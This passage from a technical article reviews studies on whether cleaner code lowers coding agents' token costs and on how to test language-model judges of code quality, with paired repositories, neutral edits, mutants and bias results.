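| sonar-sca | Slopify | 128.8 / 136.7 | 94 / 2,825 | 30.6 / 56.5 |
| sonar-caas-poc | Slopify | 26.2 / 31.5 | 16 / 855 | 179.8 / 218.9 |
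| sonarcloud-codedatalake | Slopify | 45.6 / 38.4 | 199 / 1,319 | 34.0 / 216.5 |
| commons-bcel | Vibeclean | 55.1 / 54.8 | 694 / 2,711 | 102.8 / 108.3 |
| genie | Vibeclean | 118.8 / 116.7 | 152 / 1,262 | 22.2 / 23.5 |
| ckan | Vibeclean | 133.4 / 132.1 | 1,006 / 3,632 | 69.3 / 76.5 |

In sonar-sca, degradation raised the number of issues about 30-fold, from 94 to 2,825. The code grew by only 6%, and its total complexity roughly doubled. Many of the new issues must therefore have little effect on how hard the control flow is to follow.

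An invented example from the shop shows how that can happen. After a pass of this sort, `refund` might look like this:

```python
    def refund(self, order_id):
        legacy_mode = False
        goods = self.orders.goods_total(order_id)
        if goods > 3000:
            goods = goods - goods * 10 // 100
        else:
            goods = goods
        if legacy_mode:
            return 0
        # return -goods * 1.2
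        return -self.tax.add(goods)
```

An analyser would probably flag the line that assigns `goods` to itself, the branch that never runs and the commented-out code, all of which are easy to ignore. The copied discount rule does more harm but would count as one issue at most, so an issue count is a poor measure of how much worse the design has become.

Slopify also changed complexity more than Vibeclean did. It raised complexity per thousand lines by 22% in sonar-caas-poc, by 85% in sonar-sca, and to more than six times its original level in sonarcloud-codedatalake. Vibeclean removed most of the issues but lowered complexity by only 5% to 9%. Much of its work was tidying, such as replacing repeated text with a constant, deleting commented-out code and updating old idioms. It also broke up some oversized code, including switch statements of more than 200 lines and a class of 2,800 lines,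 but this spreads complexity over more methods without removing it. The agents declined to fix a handful of the largest god structures, so both versions in those pairs still contain them.

Cleaning can also add other kinds of flaws. When Hagatulah and colleagues had agents clean up short programs, one run raised the number of duplicated-code findings in one language from 290 to 705. A "cleaner" repository has fewer issues of the listed kinds, but not necessarily a better design.

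One weakness of the set is that all three degraded repositories are private SonarSource code, while all three cleaned ones are public. The private code can't have been in the tested model's training data, but the public code probably was, in its original, messier form. If the two kinds of pair gave different results, the cause could be the direction of the edits, the model's memory of the public code or the depth of the changes.

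### Feature requests that lead into the mess

Trivedi and Schmitt made each task involve code where the two versions differ most, because messy files can't slow down an agent that never opens them. The instructions describe only what a user would observe and name no files or functions, so the agent has to find the relevant code itself. Hidden tests then check the result through the public interface.

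One agent mapped the differences between the two versions, and another proposed tasks. Trivedi and Schmitt chose the best tasks and edited them, and a third agent wrote the instructions, the hidden tests and a reference solution. The reference solution had to pass the hidden tests on both versions, and the untouched repository had to fail them, which SmellBench does not require.

A task for Genie, a program that launches computing jobs, illustrates the difficulty. Genie times every launch and records whether it failed, but not where. The agent has to add a tag, chosen from a fixed list, that names the stage that failed. If an error passes through several layers of error handling, the tag must name the innermost stage. A successful launch must not have the tag.

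Of the 33 tasks, 13 involve one dense method or class, and 14 need changes in two or more modules. The other six are calibration tasks, such as adding a log line where both versions are identical. They serve as controls, like raising the discount threshold in the tightly coupled shop.

The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It did each task ten times on each version, for 660 trials in all, without being told that the experiment was about cleanliness.

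### The same success rate with less reading

Cleaner code didn't help the agent complete its tasks. On average, its work passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner repositories and 92.1% in the messier ones. Both rates were so high that there was little room for cleaner code to show a large benefit. Trivedi and Schmitt also tried a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but left it out because it failed too often for them to compare its costs. Harder tasks, or a model of intermediate ability, might have shown whether messy code makes agents fail.

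The agent did use fewer tokens on cleaner code, with input tokens down 7.1% and output tokens down 8.5%. Input tokens are everything the model reads, including the conversation so far, which it rereads at every turn. The agent also went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. These revisits fell in all six pairs, by between 7% (ckan) and 69% (commons-bcel), so machine editing is unlikely to explain the drop.

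Trivedi and Schmitt read a revisit as a sign that the agent is unsure about an earlier edit. File layout might explain some revisits more simply. If degradation merges three modules into one file, an agent that needs to look at all three will keep returning to that file, however confident it is. The agent opened 3% more distinct files on cleaner code, which fits this explanation, though the difference is small.

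The saving in tokens came mostly from one kind of task:

| Tasks | Number | Input tokens | Files read | Revisits | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dense method or class | 13 | +1.8% | +11.2% | −20.2% | −9.3% |
| Two or more modules | 14 | −10.7% | −0.6% | −50.8% | +2.2% |
| Calibration | 6 | +3.8% | +2.0% | −75.0% | +12.0% |

(Negative figures mean less on the cleaner side. The 75% drop in the calibration row amounts to three rereads in a single task.)

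Dense code took the agent no more effort than its tidied version, which is surprising because a huge method is a textbook example of code that is hard to work with. Trivedi and Schmitt attribute this to tidying scattering the logic over more methods and files, so the agent has less to work out in each place but has to visit more of them.

On the calibration tasks, input tokens differed by almost 4% between the two versions, which should have used the same number. An average over six tasks is less stable than one over 33, but this still makes the overall difference of 7% less convincing.

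Individual tasks varied far more. Leaving out calibration, the cleaner side used anywhere from 47% fewer input tokens to 44% more, with a median of 4.5% fewer. It used fewer on 16 of 27 tasks. A fair coin flipped 27 times would come up heads at least 16 times about 22% of the time. The 7.1% comes from adding up all the tasks' average token counts, so the tasks that used the most tokens count most, and Trivedi and Schmitt give no confidence interval for it.

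Token use varied widely even among runs of the same task on the same code. In a group of ten runs, the highest count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. In one ckan task, runs on the cleaner version used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million tokens. To reduce this noise, Trivedi and Schmitt dropped any run more than 50% away from the median for its group, which removed 9.7% of runs. But if messy code occasionally sends an agent badly astray, this filter could discard those runs and hide a real effect.

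### Two clean-ups that turned out differently

Trivedi and Schmitt describe two tasks in detail to show why cleaning sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't.

In commons-bcel, a library for working with compiled Java programs, the agent had to add a note to each instruction in a printed listing, showing its effect on the stack (the program's working memory). On the messier side, two methods each handled the instructions in a switch statement several hundred lines long. The cleaning pipeline replaced each of them with a short method that calls about ten named helpers. In outline, with invented names:

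```java
// messier side
String describe(int opcode) {
    switch (opcode) {
        case GOTO:   // several hundred lines of cases follow
    }
}

// cleaner side
String describe(int opcode) {
    switch (opcode) {
        case GOTO:     return describeJump(opcode);
        case NEWARRAY: return describeNewArray(opcode);
        // and so on
    }
}
```

On the cleaner side, the agent used 35% fewer input tokens, opened 25% fewer files and took 32% fewer turns, even though one file was almost the same size on both sides and another was longer on the cleaner side. Trivedi and Schmitt say it helped that the agent could search for the right helper by name instead of reading the whole switch. The blog post *You don't need to make code spotless for AI* (2026) likewise concludes from the study that code for agents has to be navigable.

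The other task was to limit how many jobs a Genie cluster may run at once. The pipeline had left the main launch logic unchanged and moved some of the surrounding code into helpers. The agent used 8% more input tokens in the cleaner repository. Trivedi and Schmitt conclude that the agent had more methods to look through and no easier way to find the right one.

That explanation is plausible, but the example is too weak to establish it. Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a difference of around 10% on one task may be noise, and the agent's output tokens fell by 5% in this example. A ckan task that cost 44% more in the cleaner version of the repository would have been a better test, but they don't explain that result.

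### Eight thousand missing comments

The pairs were supposed to differ only in cleanliness, but in sonar-caas-poc, degradation had also removed about 8,200 lines of comments, almost one for every three lines of code. Most were long descriptions of functions, section headings and explanations of private helpers.

This could have distorted the result in either direction. A comment such as "keep in sync with the launch-rate file" can lead an agent straight to the other file it needs to change, while a comment that only repeats the next line gives the agent more to read without helping. Because one side had 8,200 extra lines, a difference in tokens can't be attributed to the code alone.

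Trivedi and Schmitt checked this by evening out the comments in four of the six pairs. They deleted redundant comments from the side that had more of them. Where a function appeared on both sides but had its description on only one, they restored it on the other. They kept comments on code that appeared on only one side. They also removed markers such as `TODO` and the notes that make an analyser ignore a line, but didn't change the code. The agent then did each task five more times on each side.

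| Pair | Extra comment lines on the cleaner side, before → after | Difference in input tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| sonar-caas-poc | 8,205 → 223 | +1.2% → −18.0% |
| sonar-sca | 1,281 → −558 | +1.3% → −8.5% |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | −258 → −292 | −29.0% → −30.6% |
| genie | 54 → 56 | +5.2% → +3.0% |

In the last two pairs, the comments were already fairly even, so the main change was the loss of several hundred markers. The token difference hardly changed, which suggests that markers have little effect. In the first two pairs, the cleaner side went from using slightly more tokens to using clearly fewer. In sonar-caas-poc, the comments had apparently hidden a token saving of up to 18%.

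Some of that 18% may reflect shorter files, since most of the deleted comments came from the cleaner side. Trivedi and Schmitt therefore adjusted for the length of the files that the agent read, which changed the difference from +2.9% to −13.0%.

This adjusted shift of almost 16 percentage points is odd, because adjusting for length should have removed most of it if comments increased token use only by making files longer. Perhaps the comments also led the agent to files it didn't need, or perhaps five runs per task are too few, given how much identical runs vary. Trivedi and Schmitt conclude that comments didn't create the advantage of clean code. But because evening out the comments involved a lot of manual work, they don't claim that their main results understate that advantage.

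An unplanned change in comments was large enough to hide one pair's entire result. A tester can check for this in seconds by counting comment lines in both versions of a repository before running any agents. A pipeline that makes degraded repositories could also forbid its agents to edit comments unless the code they describe is removed.

### How far the savings can be trusted

The evidence that both versions in each pair behave the same is not strong enough. Trivedi and Schmitt accept two versions as equivalent if they pass the same tests with equal coverage, or if they pass slightly different test suites adapted to the restructured code. Soares and colleagues pointed out that adapted tests are a weaker check, and Trivedi and Schmitt did no differential testing with generated inputs. Sonar-sca gained more than 2,700 issues. If one in a thousand of the edits behind them introduced a bug that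 the tests missed, the messier version would have two or three such bugs.

They also didn't check whether the agent broke anything else while adding a feature. The hidden tests cover only the new feature, so an agent could pass them all and still leave other tests in the repository failing. If that happened more often on messy code, the equal pass rates would hide the harm done by the mess. The token comparison would also be unfair, because careless work can use fewer tokens.

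The issue counts are circular evidence that the degraded side is worse, because Slopify adds the kinds of issues SonarQube flags. Trivedi and Schmitt don't report asking any programmers which side they would rather maintain. The measurements of the agent's work are better evidence, since they show how the mess affects real changes, but they cover only one model in one agent program. The tasks also target the places where the two sides differ most, so the savings on everyday work are probably smaller. Using 7% fewer tokens doesn't necessarily lower the bill by 7% either, because the count treats cached text, which is cheaper to reread, the same as other text.

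SonarSource has an obvious interest in the answer. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge on the blog that theirs is "not a third-party study", but the post claims more than the paper supports. It says the cleaner side of every pair was cheaper, although the agent used about 5% more input tokens on the cleaner side of genie. It also says the agent reached its first edit sooner on the cleaner side of every pair, but in ckan it took 17.5% more turns to do so. Sonar's headline, *Your AI bill is a code quality problem*, is stronger still, even though 11 of the 27 tasks cost more on clean code.

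### Evidence from outside SonarSource

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) found a larger association between code quality and token cost. It measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 produced by a rival company, CodeScene, where Borg works. The study used 465 code changes written by agents in 246 repositories. Four agents reviewed each change and a fifth fixed what they found. The researchers repeated this with three language models.

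For changes of the same size, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. The typical unhealthy change scored 2.8 and the typical healthy one 9.7, a gap that corresponds to roughly 22% to 35% fewer tokens for the healthy change. The difference arose mostly during review, where agents took more turns on unhealthy code but didn't make more comments.

However, the association disappeared once Gullstrand Heander and colleagues controlled for file size. They think poor code raises costs by making files larger. But large files may also cost more to review even when they're well designed, and a study of existing code can't separate these explanations. Testing minimal pairs with equal file sizes could isolate the effect of design. The commons-bcel task comes close, since its cost fell by a third although its files didn't shrink, but it is only one task.

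In *Does clean code matter anymore?*, the blogger fffej ran a small informal test comparing a carefully designed program with a careless one, each built up in ten steps. Both worked, and they took about the same time and tokens. Without the dead code it had accumulated, the careless program would have been only 900 lines long, compared with 1,250 for the careful one. One person's experiment is weak evidence, but it shows that "clean" code can give an agent more to read.

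Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, studied code that agents had written. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent made each later change twice, starting once from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from its own. The comparison covers five agent programs, two models and 1,996 pairs of attempts.

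Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap came mainly from bugs already in the agents' code, which failed tests from an earlier change in 68% of cases. When it passed all the earlier tests and the new task wasn't already done, agents did about as well as they did from the developers' code. They solved the new task and kept the earlier tests passing 2.7 points more often (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

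Pan and colleagues then tested whether six features of this test-passing code predicted when it would hinder the next task. The features included the size of the change, its cognitive complexity and the number of other parts that depend on it. None predicted hindrance. Taken at face value, this suggests that raising a complexity score may not be a reliable way to make code harder to work on.

But only 36 attempts counted as hindered, too few to rule out a large effect of cognitive complexity in either direction. The interval runs from about one-ninth the odds of hindrance to about five times the odds for each standard deviation of complexity. Simpler code was also linked to the opposite outcome, in which the agent succeeded when it started from its own code but failed when it started from the developers'. Pan and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory.

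Their comparison is also much milder than Slopify's. The developers' changes had a median of 17 lines, so the two starting points may have differed very little in design. The token figures don't conflict with Trivedi and Schmitt's either. Where agents succeeded from both starting points, they used about 3% more tokens when starting from their own code, with an interval from roughly 3% fewer to 8% more.

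One of their examples shows how code can pass its tests and still cause trouble later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developer had defined a replacement once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places that needed it at the time. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. But code that the project added later relied on the shared definition. When the agent had to let users write a range of weekdays ending in Sunday, 8 of 10 tests failed on its version because `xrange` was undefined.

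Pan and colleagues found that agents solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often when they inherited code that failed earlier tests than when they started from the developers' code. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, the mess had no measurable effect on success. A few hidden bugs left by a pipeline that degrades repositories could therefore do more harm than the bad design it was meant to create.

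## Testing language-model judges with paired code

Bad design can affect how a coding agent works, for instance by making it reread files or use more tokens. An LLM judge gives only a verdict, so the tester has to work out what the verdict was based on. Suppose a judge is shown the shop program beside its tightly coupled variant and picks the original. The reason may be the variant's hard-coded tax policy, but it could also be that the original contains code from the judge's training data, is longer, or came first.

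Neutral edits help to separate these explanations. The tester makes a copy that differs from the original about as much as the degraded variant does, but whose design is just as good as the original's. If the judge picks the original over the degraded variant but has no preference between the original and this copy, the worse design probably explains its choice. If it picks the original over both, at least part of its preference has some other cause.

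### Changing one surface feature at a time

The simplest experiments change only one property at a time. Simoes and Venson did this with twelve Java classes, varying the comments, names and analyser warnings separately. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran a larger experiment on contest programs. For each of five programming languages, they took one correct and one incorrect human solution to each of 200 problems and removed all the comments. They then asked eight language models whether each program was correct, before and after six kinds of edit. None of the edits changes what a program does, so a reliable judge would give the same answer each time.

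These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs:

| Edit | Correct programs it accepted | Incorrect programs it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Comment saying an expert wrote it | 81.3% | 39.8% |
| Comment saying a beginner wrote it | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 68.8% | 23.5% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 84.3% | 48.2% |
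| One added function that nothing calls | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| Eight added functions that nothing calls | 89.3% | 53.4% |

The gap between the two columns is 43 points without an edit and between 36 and 45 points with one. So Gemini was still nearly as good at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, but it accepted both kinds either more often or less often, depending on the edit. The effects of a misleading comment should largely cancel out if both versions in a pair have it, but the comment could decide the verdict if only one does.

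Some effects were much larger. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 49% of the correct Python programs, but 83% when the same programs began with the words "correct code". GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8% when comments misdescribed the task. These models are all old by late 2026, and newer ones may be steadier. But greater capability alone didn't make a judge steadier, since misleading comments affected GPT-4o more than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

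Gemini judged programs more harshly when their names were replaced with random single letters. It judged them more leniently when the random names had two or more letters, and the longer the names, the more lenient it was, though human readers would probably find such names a nuisance. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges treat long names as a sign of sophistication, but this is only a guess. Adding functions had a consistent effect only when there were several of them. Adding eight also made the programs almost six times as long, so length alone may explain the effect.

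All six of these edits are neutral when a judge is assessing correctness, but only the remarks about the author's skill and the words "correct code" come close to neutral when it is assessing design. Meaningless names, uncalled functions and false comments make code harder to maintain, so a good design judge should mark them down. A tester therefore can't assume that edits that are harmless in a study of correctness are also harmless in a study of design.

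Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases before giving its verdict. The misleading comments then lowered its acceptance of correct programs by 3 points instead of 11. But its accuracy on unedited programs fell from about 72% to 67%.

### Programs damaged by a chosen amount

Those judges were rating correctness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, tested whether judges can rate design quality too. They score a program by how much work it needs before a team could use it:

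| Score | Meaning | Number of rules | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ready to use | 5 | Rewrite a loop in a functional style |
| 4 | Works, but needs minor tidying | 10 | Replace descriptive names with single letters |
| 3 | Works, but needs major restructuring | 9 | Copy helper functions into their callers |
| 2 | Has a bug with a small, local fix | 11 | Make a loop stop one step early or late |
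| 1 | Has a bug that needs major restructuring | 10 | Remove the case that ends a recursion |
| 0 | Not worth repairing | None | Pair the program with an unrelated task |

Each rule is an English instruction with a "score ceiling", the highest score a program can have after the change. The rules with a ceiling of 3 are much the same as the degradation operators for the shop program. If a program goes through several changes, the lowest ceiling sets its target score:

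$$s = \min_i c(u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the rule used in step $i$ and $c(u_i)$ is its ceiling. A program that gets single-letter names (ceiling 4) and then duplicated logic (ceiling 3) has a target of 3.

Wang and colleagues started from reference solutions to up to 100 tasks from each of four sets of hard programming problems. They made the other programs as follows:

1. Use the rules with a ceiling of 5 to write alternative good solutions.
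2. Pick a target score, and a random series of rules whose lowest ceiling matches it.
3. For each rule, have a language model check that the rule applies to the program and then make the change.
4. Run the tests. Keep a program aimed at 3 or 4 only if it passes them all, and one aimed at 1 or 2 only if it fails at least one.
5. From the programs with each target score, select ones that differ as much as possible from one another.
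6. Have a programmer confirm or correct every score.

The resulting set has 1,962 programs in Python, Java and C++, averaging 58 lines. The programmer in step 6 spent about 25 seconds on each program and kept the target score for 73% of them. Two other programmers scored a tenth of the set, and agreement was almost perfect.

That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. The programmer saw what had changed from the good version and which rules had produced the change. It is easy to agree that someone has copied a helper into its callers. Whether a reader who saw only the finished code would find it worse is a separate question, and the judges saw only the finished code. (SmellBench's judge, which gave restored originals nearly full marks, likewise had an analysis of the planted change to work from.)

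The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. For the quality test, Wang and colleagues used only programs that work, and counted those with a score of 5 as good and those with 3 or 4 as degraded. Let TP be the number of good programs the judge calls good, FN the good ones it calls degraded, TN the degraded ones it calls degraded, and FP the degraded ones it calls good. Let G and D be the total numbers of good and degraded programs, and A and R the numbers that the judge approves and rejects. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, give a formula that comes to:

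$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{G \cdot D \cdot A \cdot R}}$$

An MCC of 1 means every answer is right, 0 means the answers are no better than guessing, and −1 means every answer is wrong. Unlike the F1 score, it doesn't reward a judge for answering "yes" every time. Suppose there are 100 good programs and 100 degraded ones. A judge that approves 60 of the good programs and 50 of the degraded ones has an MCC of 0.10, or 10%. A judge that approves 70 of the good programs and 30 of the degraded ones has an MCC of 0.40, or 40%.

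Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with three ways of organising the judging. The results depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Typical MCC |
|---|---|
| Is this program for a different task altogether? | Above 75%, with one result of 46% |
| Does it work? | 35% to 40% with the simplest method |
| Among programs that work, is this one good? | 5% to 15% |
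| Does it need major restructuring or only a small fix? | 10% at most |

A judge can check its answers to the first two questions against the task description. It can trace the code on an example, and one of the three methods also let it run the program, which raised the MCC for "does it work?" by about a fifth. It has no such check for quality. Wang and colleagues suspect that judges without a detailed definition of quality rely on superficial features, such as missing comments, but they didn't test this.

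Harsh marking may explain part of the low result. The average true score, excluding programs paired with unrelated tasks, was 2.9, while the judges' averages ranged from 1.4 to 2.4. A judge that hardly ever gives a 5 will fail nearly every good program, even if it ranks programs sensibly. Suppose it gives a 5 to 10 of 100 good programs and to 5 of 200 degraded ones. Good programs are then four times as likely to get full marks, but the MCC is only 16%. Asking the judge to choose between two versions avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on a cutoff for "good".

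Older formulas that measure how closely a program's text resembles the reference solution did better on quality, with an MCC of 25% to 33%. This is weak evidence that they measure quality, because the reference solutions count as good and every rule that damages a program also makes its text less like the original. A formula can therefore do fairly well by detecting edits, and a language model might do the same when it recognises a well-known original.

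### Broken programs against harmless edits

Amin and colleagues ran a control that would detect such a habit, though for bugs instead of design. They made two sets of altered copies of 134 programs accepted in a Japanese programming contest. In each of 348 copies they planted one bug, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a loop that stops one step early. In the other 207 they made a harmless edit, either adding a comment or changing `i++` to `++i` in a loop header, where the two do the same thing.

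Four judges estimated the probability that the contest would accept each program. Amin and colleagues counted a reaction when a judge's estimate for the altered program was more than 0.05 below its estimate for the unaltered one. They excluded cases where the estimate for the unaltered program was below 0.5.

| Judge | Reacted to a bug | Reacted to a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 113 of 144 (78%) | 11 of 92 (12%) |
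| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 225 of 296 (76%) | 27 of 180 (15%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 of 287 (56%) | 14 of 179 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 137 of 200 (69%) | 1 of 129 (1%) |

Claude looks at least as useful for finding bugs as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek when the last column is included, because it almost never reacted to edits that didn't change what the code does. The other columns alone would favor GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. DeepSeek was by far the best of the four at predicting which real submissions the contest had accepted, and Claude had the lowest score. A judge that is accurate on ordinary programs may therefore still react to irrelevant changes.

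Some of the judges' reactions to harmless edits may be random. Amin and colleagues found 17 cases in which a contestant submitted an identical program twice in a row and the scores differed, even with the setting meant to minimise randomness. Leaving out programs with low first scores makes the problem worse, because some of the remaining scores are high by chance and will drop on a second reading. A tester can measure the effect by scoring every original twice.

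The harmless edits were also tiny. That suits bugs that change a single symbol, but creating a god class moves dozens of lines. A judge that ignores a switch to `++i` might still react when half the methods have moved, so a design test needs neutral edits as large as the damaging edits they are compared with.

### Where judges and developers disagree

A judge that ignores neutral edits may still rate code on different qualities than the people who will maintain it would. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with real developers' choices between two pieces of AI-written code. It used about 500 choices from each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing code on request, and answering questions in a chat.

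Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each order. Counting only the pairs on which a judge gave the same answer both times, the best judge agreed with the developer on 68% of completions, 56% of edits and 67% of chat answers. On 30 examples from each setting, the majority choice of a group of human annotators matched the developer's for 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers. A judge therefore can't reasonably be expected to reach 100%, and on chat answers the best one was close to the human figure.

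Many judges changed their answer when the order of the pair changed. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with developers on 67% of chat answers when it was consistent, but on only 28% overall. The overall figure is far below chance, so it presumably counts every switch as a mistake. If so, Llama switched on about 58% of the pairs. Leaving out the switched pairs makes such a judge look much better than it would be in use.

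To compare how developers and the judges chose between answers, Mittal and colleagues listed ways in which the pairs differed and had a language model mark which answer did better on each. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weights. For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the logic did what was needed, and less to whether the code was explicit and clear. They also gave clarity less weight in edits. In chat, they favored long explanations more than developers did and gave less weight to details specific to the developer's problem.

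A judge that undervalues clarity could easily overlook a degraded variant whose main fault is being hard to follow. But the two answers in each pair came from different models and differed in many ways at once, so these weights depend on how well the statistical model separates those differences. Minimal pairs, in which the two versions differ only in clarity, would give a more direct answer because a tester could compare developers' choices with judges' choices without estimating any weights.

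### Four versions of each program

These studies supply the parts of a better test. For each program, the tester prepares an original, a degraded variant, a neutral edit and a buggy mutant (a copy with one small bug and the same design). For the shop program, the degraded variant could be the one with three copies of the discount. The other two might contain these changes:

```python
# neutral edit, in OrderService: replaces _total
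    def _amount_due(self, order_id):
        discounted = self.prices.discounted(self.orders.goods_total(order_id))
        return self.tax.add(discounted)

# buggy mutant, in PriceCalculator: was "goods > 3000"
        if goods >= 3000:
```

In the neutral edit, the three public methods call `_amount_due` instead of `_total`. This changes fewer lines than the duplication does, so the tester could also reorder the classes and methods.

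The judge then makes four comparisons:

| Comparison | What to expect from a good judge of design | What a different result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original and degraded variant | It prefers the original | It can't see the flaw, or the variant isn't really worse |
| Original and neutral edit | It picks each about half the time | It recognises the original, or notices a feature that doesn't match |
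| Neutral edit and degraded variant | It prefers the neutral edit | Its preference for the original depended on the original being unedited |
| Original and buggy mutant | It prefers the original if asked which code is better overall | It isn't reading the code closely |

The third comparison may be the most useful. Both versions have been edited, and neither is likely to be in the judge's training data, so familiarity with the original can't determine which one the judge prefers.

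In the last comparison, the right answer depends on what the tester asks. If the question is only about design, an ideal judge would have no preference, because the bug doesn't affect the design. If the judge still strongly prefers the original, any bugs hidden in the degraded variants could distort the main result.

**Matching the versions.** Length is the easiest property to check. If the degraded variant is 20 lines longer, the neutral edit should be longer too, perhaps by splitting long expressions over several lines. The simplest way to match comments is to remove them all, which avoids the uneven comments that Trivedi and Schmitt had to correct in their repositories. New functions and classes should have names as natural as the old ones, but inlining `discounted` removes a helpful name. The tester can't remove that difference by matching, because losing the name is part of the harm.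 An extra version that keeps the method but calls it `process` would show how much of the judge's reaction comes from the name alone.

Neutral edits also need evidence that they are neutral, since some readers might find `_amount_due` clearer than `_total`. A few developers could compare the two versions without knowing which came first, and about half should choose each if the edit is neutral. The tester can also make some edits in both directions, for example by changing `_total` to `_amount_due` in one program and the reverse in another.

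The judge's prompt should call the versions A and B without saying where they came from. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, kept the code the same and added cues to the prompt, such as a hint that one answer was a refined version. Several cues made judges more likely to choose the answer the prompt favoured. Material that was only distracting lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing test suites from 77% to 63%. Zhao and colleagues recommend swapping the order of A and B as a standard control.

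Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't show whether its choice depends on the order of the two designs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of hardware designs written as code. Taking the majority of five answers didn't improve accuracy for the three models tested this way, because they gave the same answer all five times on more than 93% of items. But when the order of the designs was swapped, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs, mostly in favour of whichever design came first.

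The judge should also give its reasons before its verdict. In Mahmud's experiment, this raised three models' accuracy by 11 to 16 points when the instructions also told them to trace the logic step by step. Telling them to trace the logic after giving a verdict didn't help. The reasons are also useful to the tester, because a judge that prefers the original to the duplicated variant but never mentions the repeated discount may be right by accident. Among Mahmud's reviewers, Llama called 74% of the faulty designs faulty but identified the fault in only 41%.

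### A judge that picks the original 80% of the time

Suppose a tester runs this test on 100 programs, shows every pair in both orders, and gets these invented results:

| Original compared with | Picked the original both times | Picked the other version both times | Switched | Original's share of all picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded variant | 68 | 8 | 24 | 80% |
| Neutral edit | 55 | 15 | 30 | 70% |
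| Buggy mutant | 90 | 2 | 8 | 94% |

(A switch counts as half a pick for each version, so the first share is 68 + 12 = 80.)

If the tester had only the first row, they might well report that the judge recognises bad design. A judge that guessed would almost never pick the original so often, and discarding the 24 switches would raise the figure to 89%.

In the second row, where the two versions do not differ in design, the judge still picks the original 70% of the time, 20 points better than guessing. It beat guessing by 30 points in the first row, so the design flaw seems to account for about 10 of those points.

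Even the 10-point difference is uncertain. If the two comparisons vary independently, its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 20 points. With 400 programs and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 5 to 15. So a test with enough programs to show that the judge isn't guessing may have far too few to show that it reacts to the flaw.

The 70% doesn't say why the judge likes the original. It might remember the code, or the neutral edits might be slightly clumsy. But the tester can estimate how the judge would choose between the two edited versions, if each version has a fixed strength and the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The original beats the degraded variant at odds of 4 to 1 and the neutral edit at odds of 7 to 3. The odds that the neutral edit beats the degraded variant are then:

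$$\frac{0.80/0.20}{0.70/0.30} \approx 1.7$$

This means the judge should pick the neutral edit about 63% of the time, though other assumptions give somewhat different figures. The figure would be 67% if the judge recognises the original in 40% of pairs and always picks it, and otherwise goes by the code. Adding the 10 points to 50% gives 60%. Showing the judge the two edited versions would test this. If it picked the neutral edit about half the time, the apparent 10 points probably came from chance or from some way in which the neutral edits didn't match the degraded variants.

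The third row helps to rule out hidden bugs. Suppose the tests missed a bug in 7 of the 100 degraded variants, and the judge picked the original 94% of the time in those pairs. It would then have to pick the original 79% of the time in the other 93 to reach 80% overall, so hidden bugs would explain only about 1 of the 10 points. These bugs may cluster in one kind of variant, so the tester should also make this table for each flaw separately.

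### Planted flaws may be too easy

These tests all use planted flaws, which a judge may find easier to spot than natural ones. Mahmud compared planted and natural bugs in hardware designs. Each of the 42 designs had a correct version, a faulty version that a language model had written while trying to produce a working design, and a mutant with one deliberately altered operation. The 12 reviewers saw one version at a time and judged whether it met its specification.

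The models accepted 28 of the 504 real failures as correct (5.6%) but only 9 of the 504 mutants (1.8%). Ten of the 12 models accepted more real failures than mutants. They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both parts of the test (22% and 21%), so a change in overall strictness doesn't explain the difference. A test with mutants alone would have found only about a third as many wrong acceptances.

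Mahmud suggests that a mutant has one visibly wrong symbol, while a language model's mistake is in code that it wrote to look right. This is plausible, but the real failures also differ from the correct designs in more places than mutants do, so the two kinds of bug aren't equal in size. Because all 12 models reviewed the same 42 designs, a few awkward designs could account for many of the 28 misses.

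His checks on the real failures also found six designs that weren't faulty and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Before he removed them, they accounted for half the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed. Design tests have the same weakness when a variant labelled "worse", such as the shop's 21-line merged class, may not be worse.

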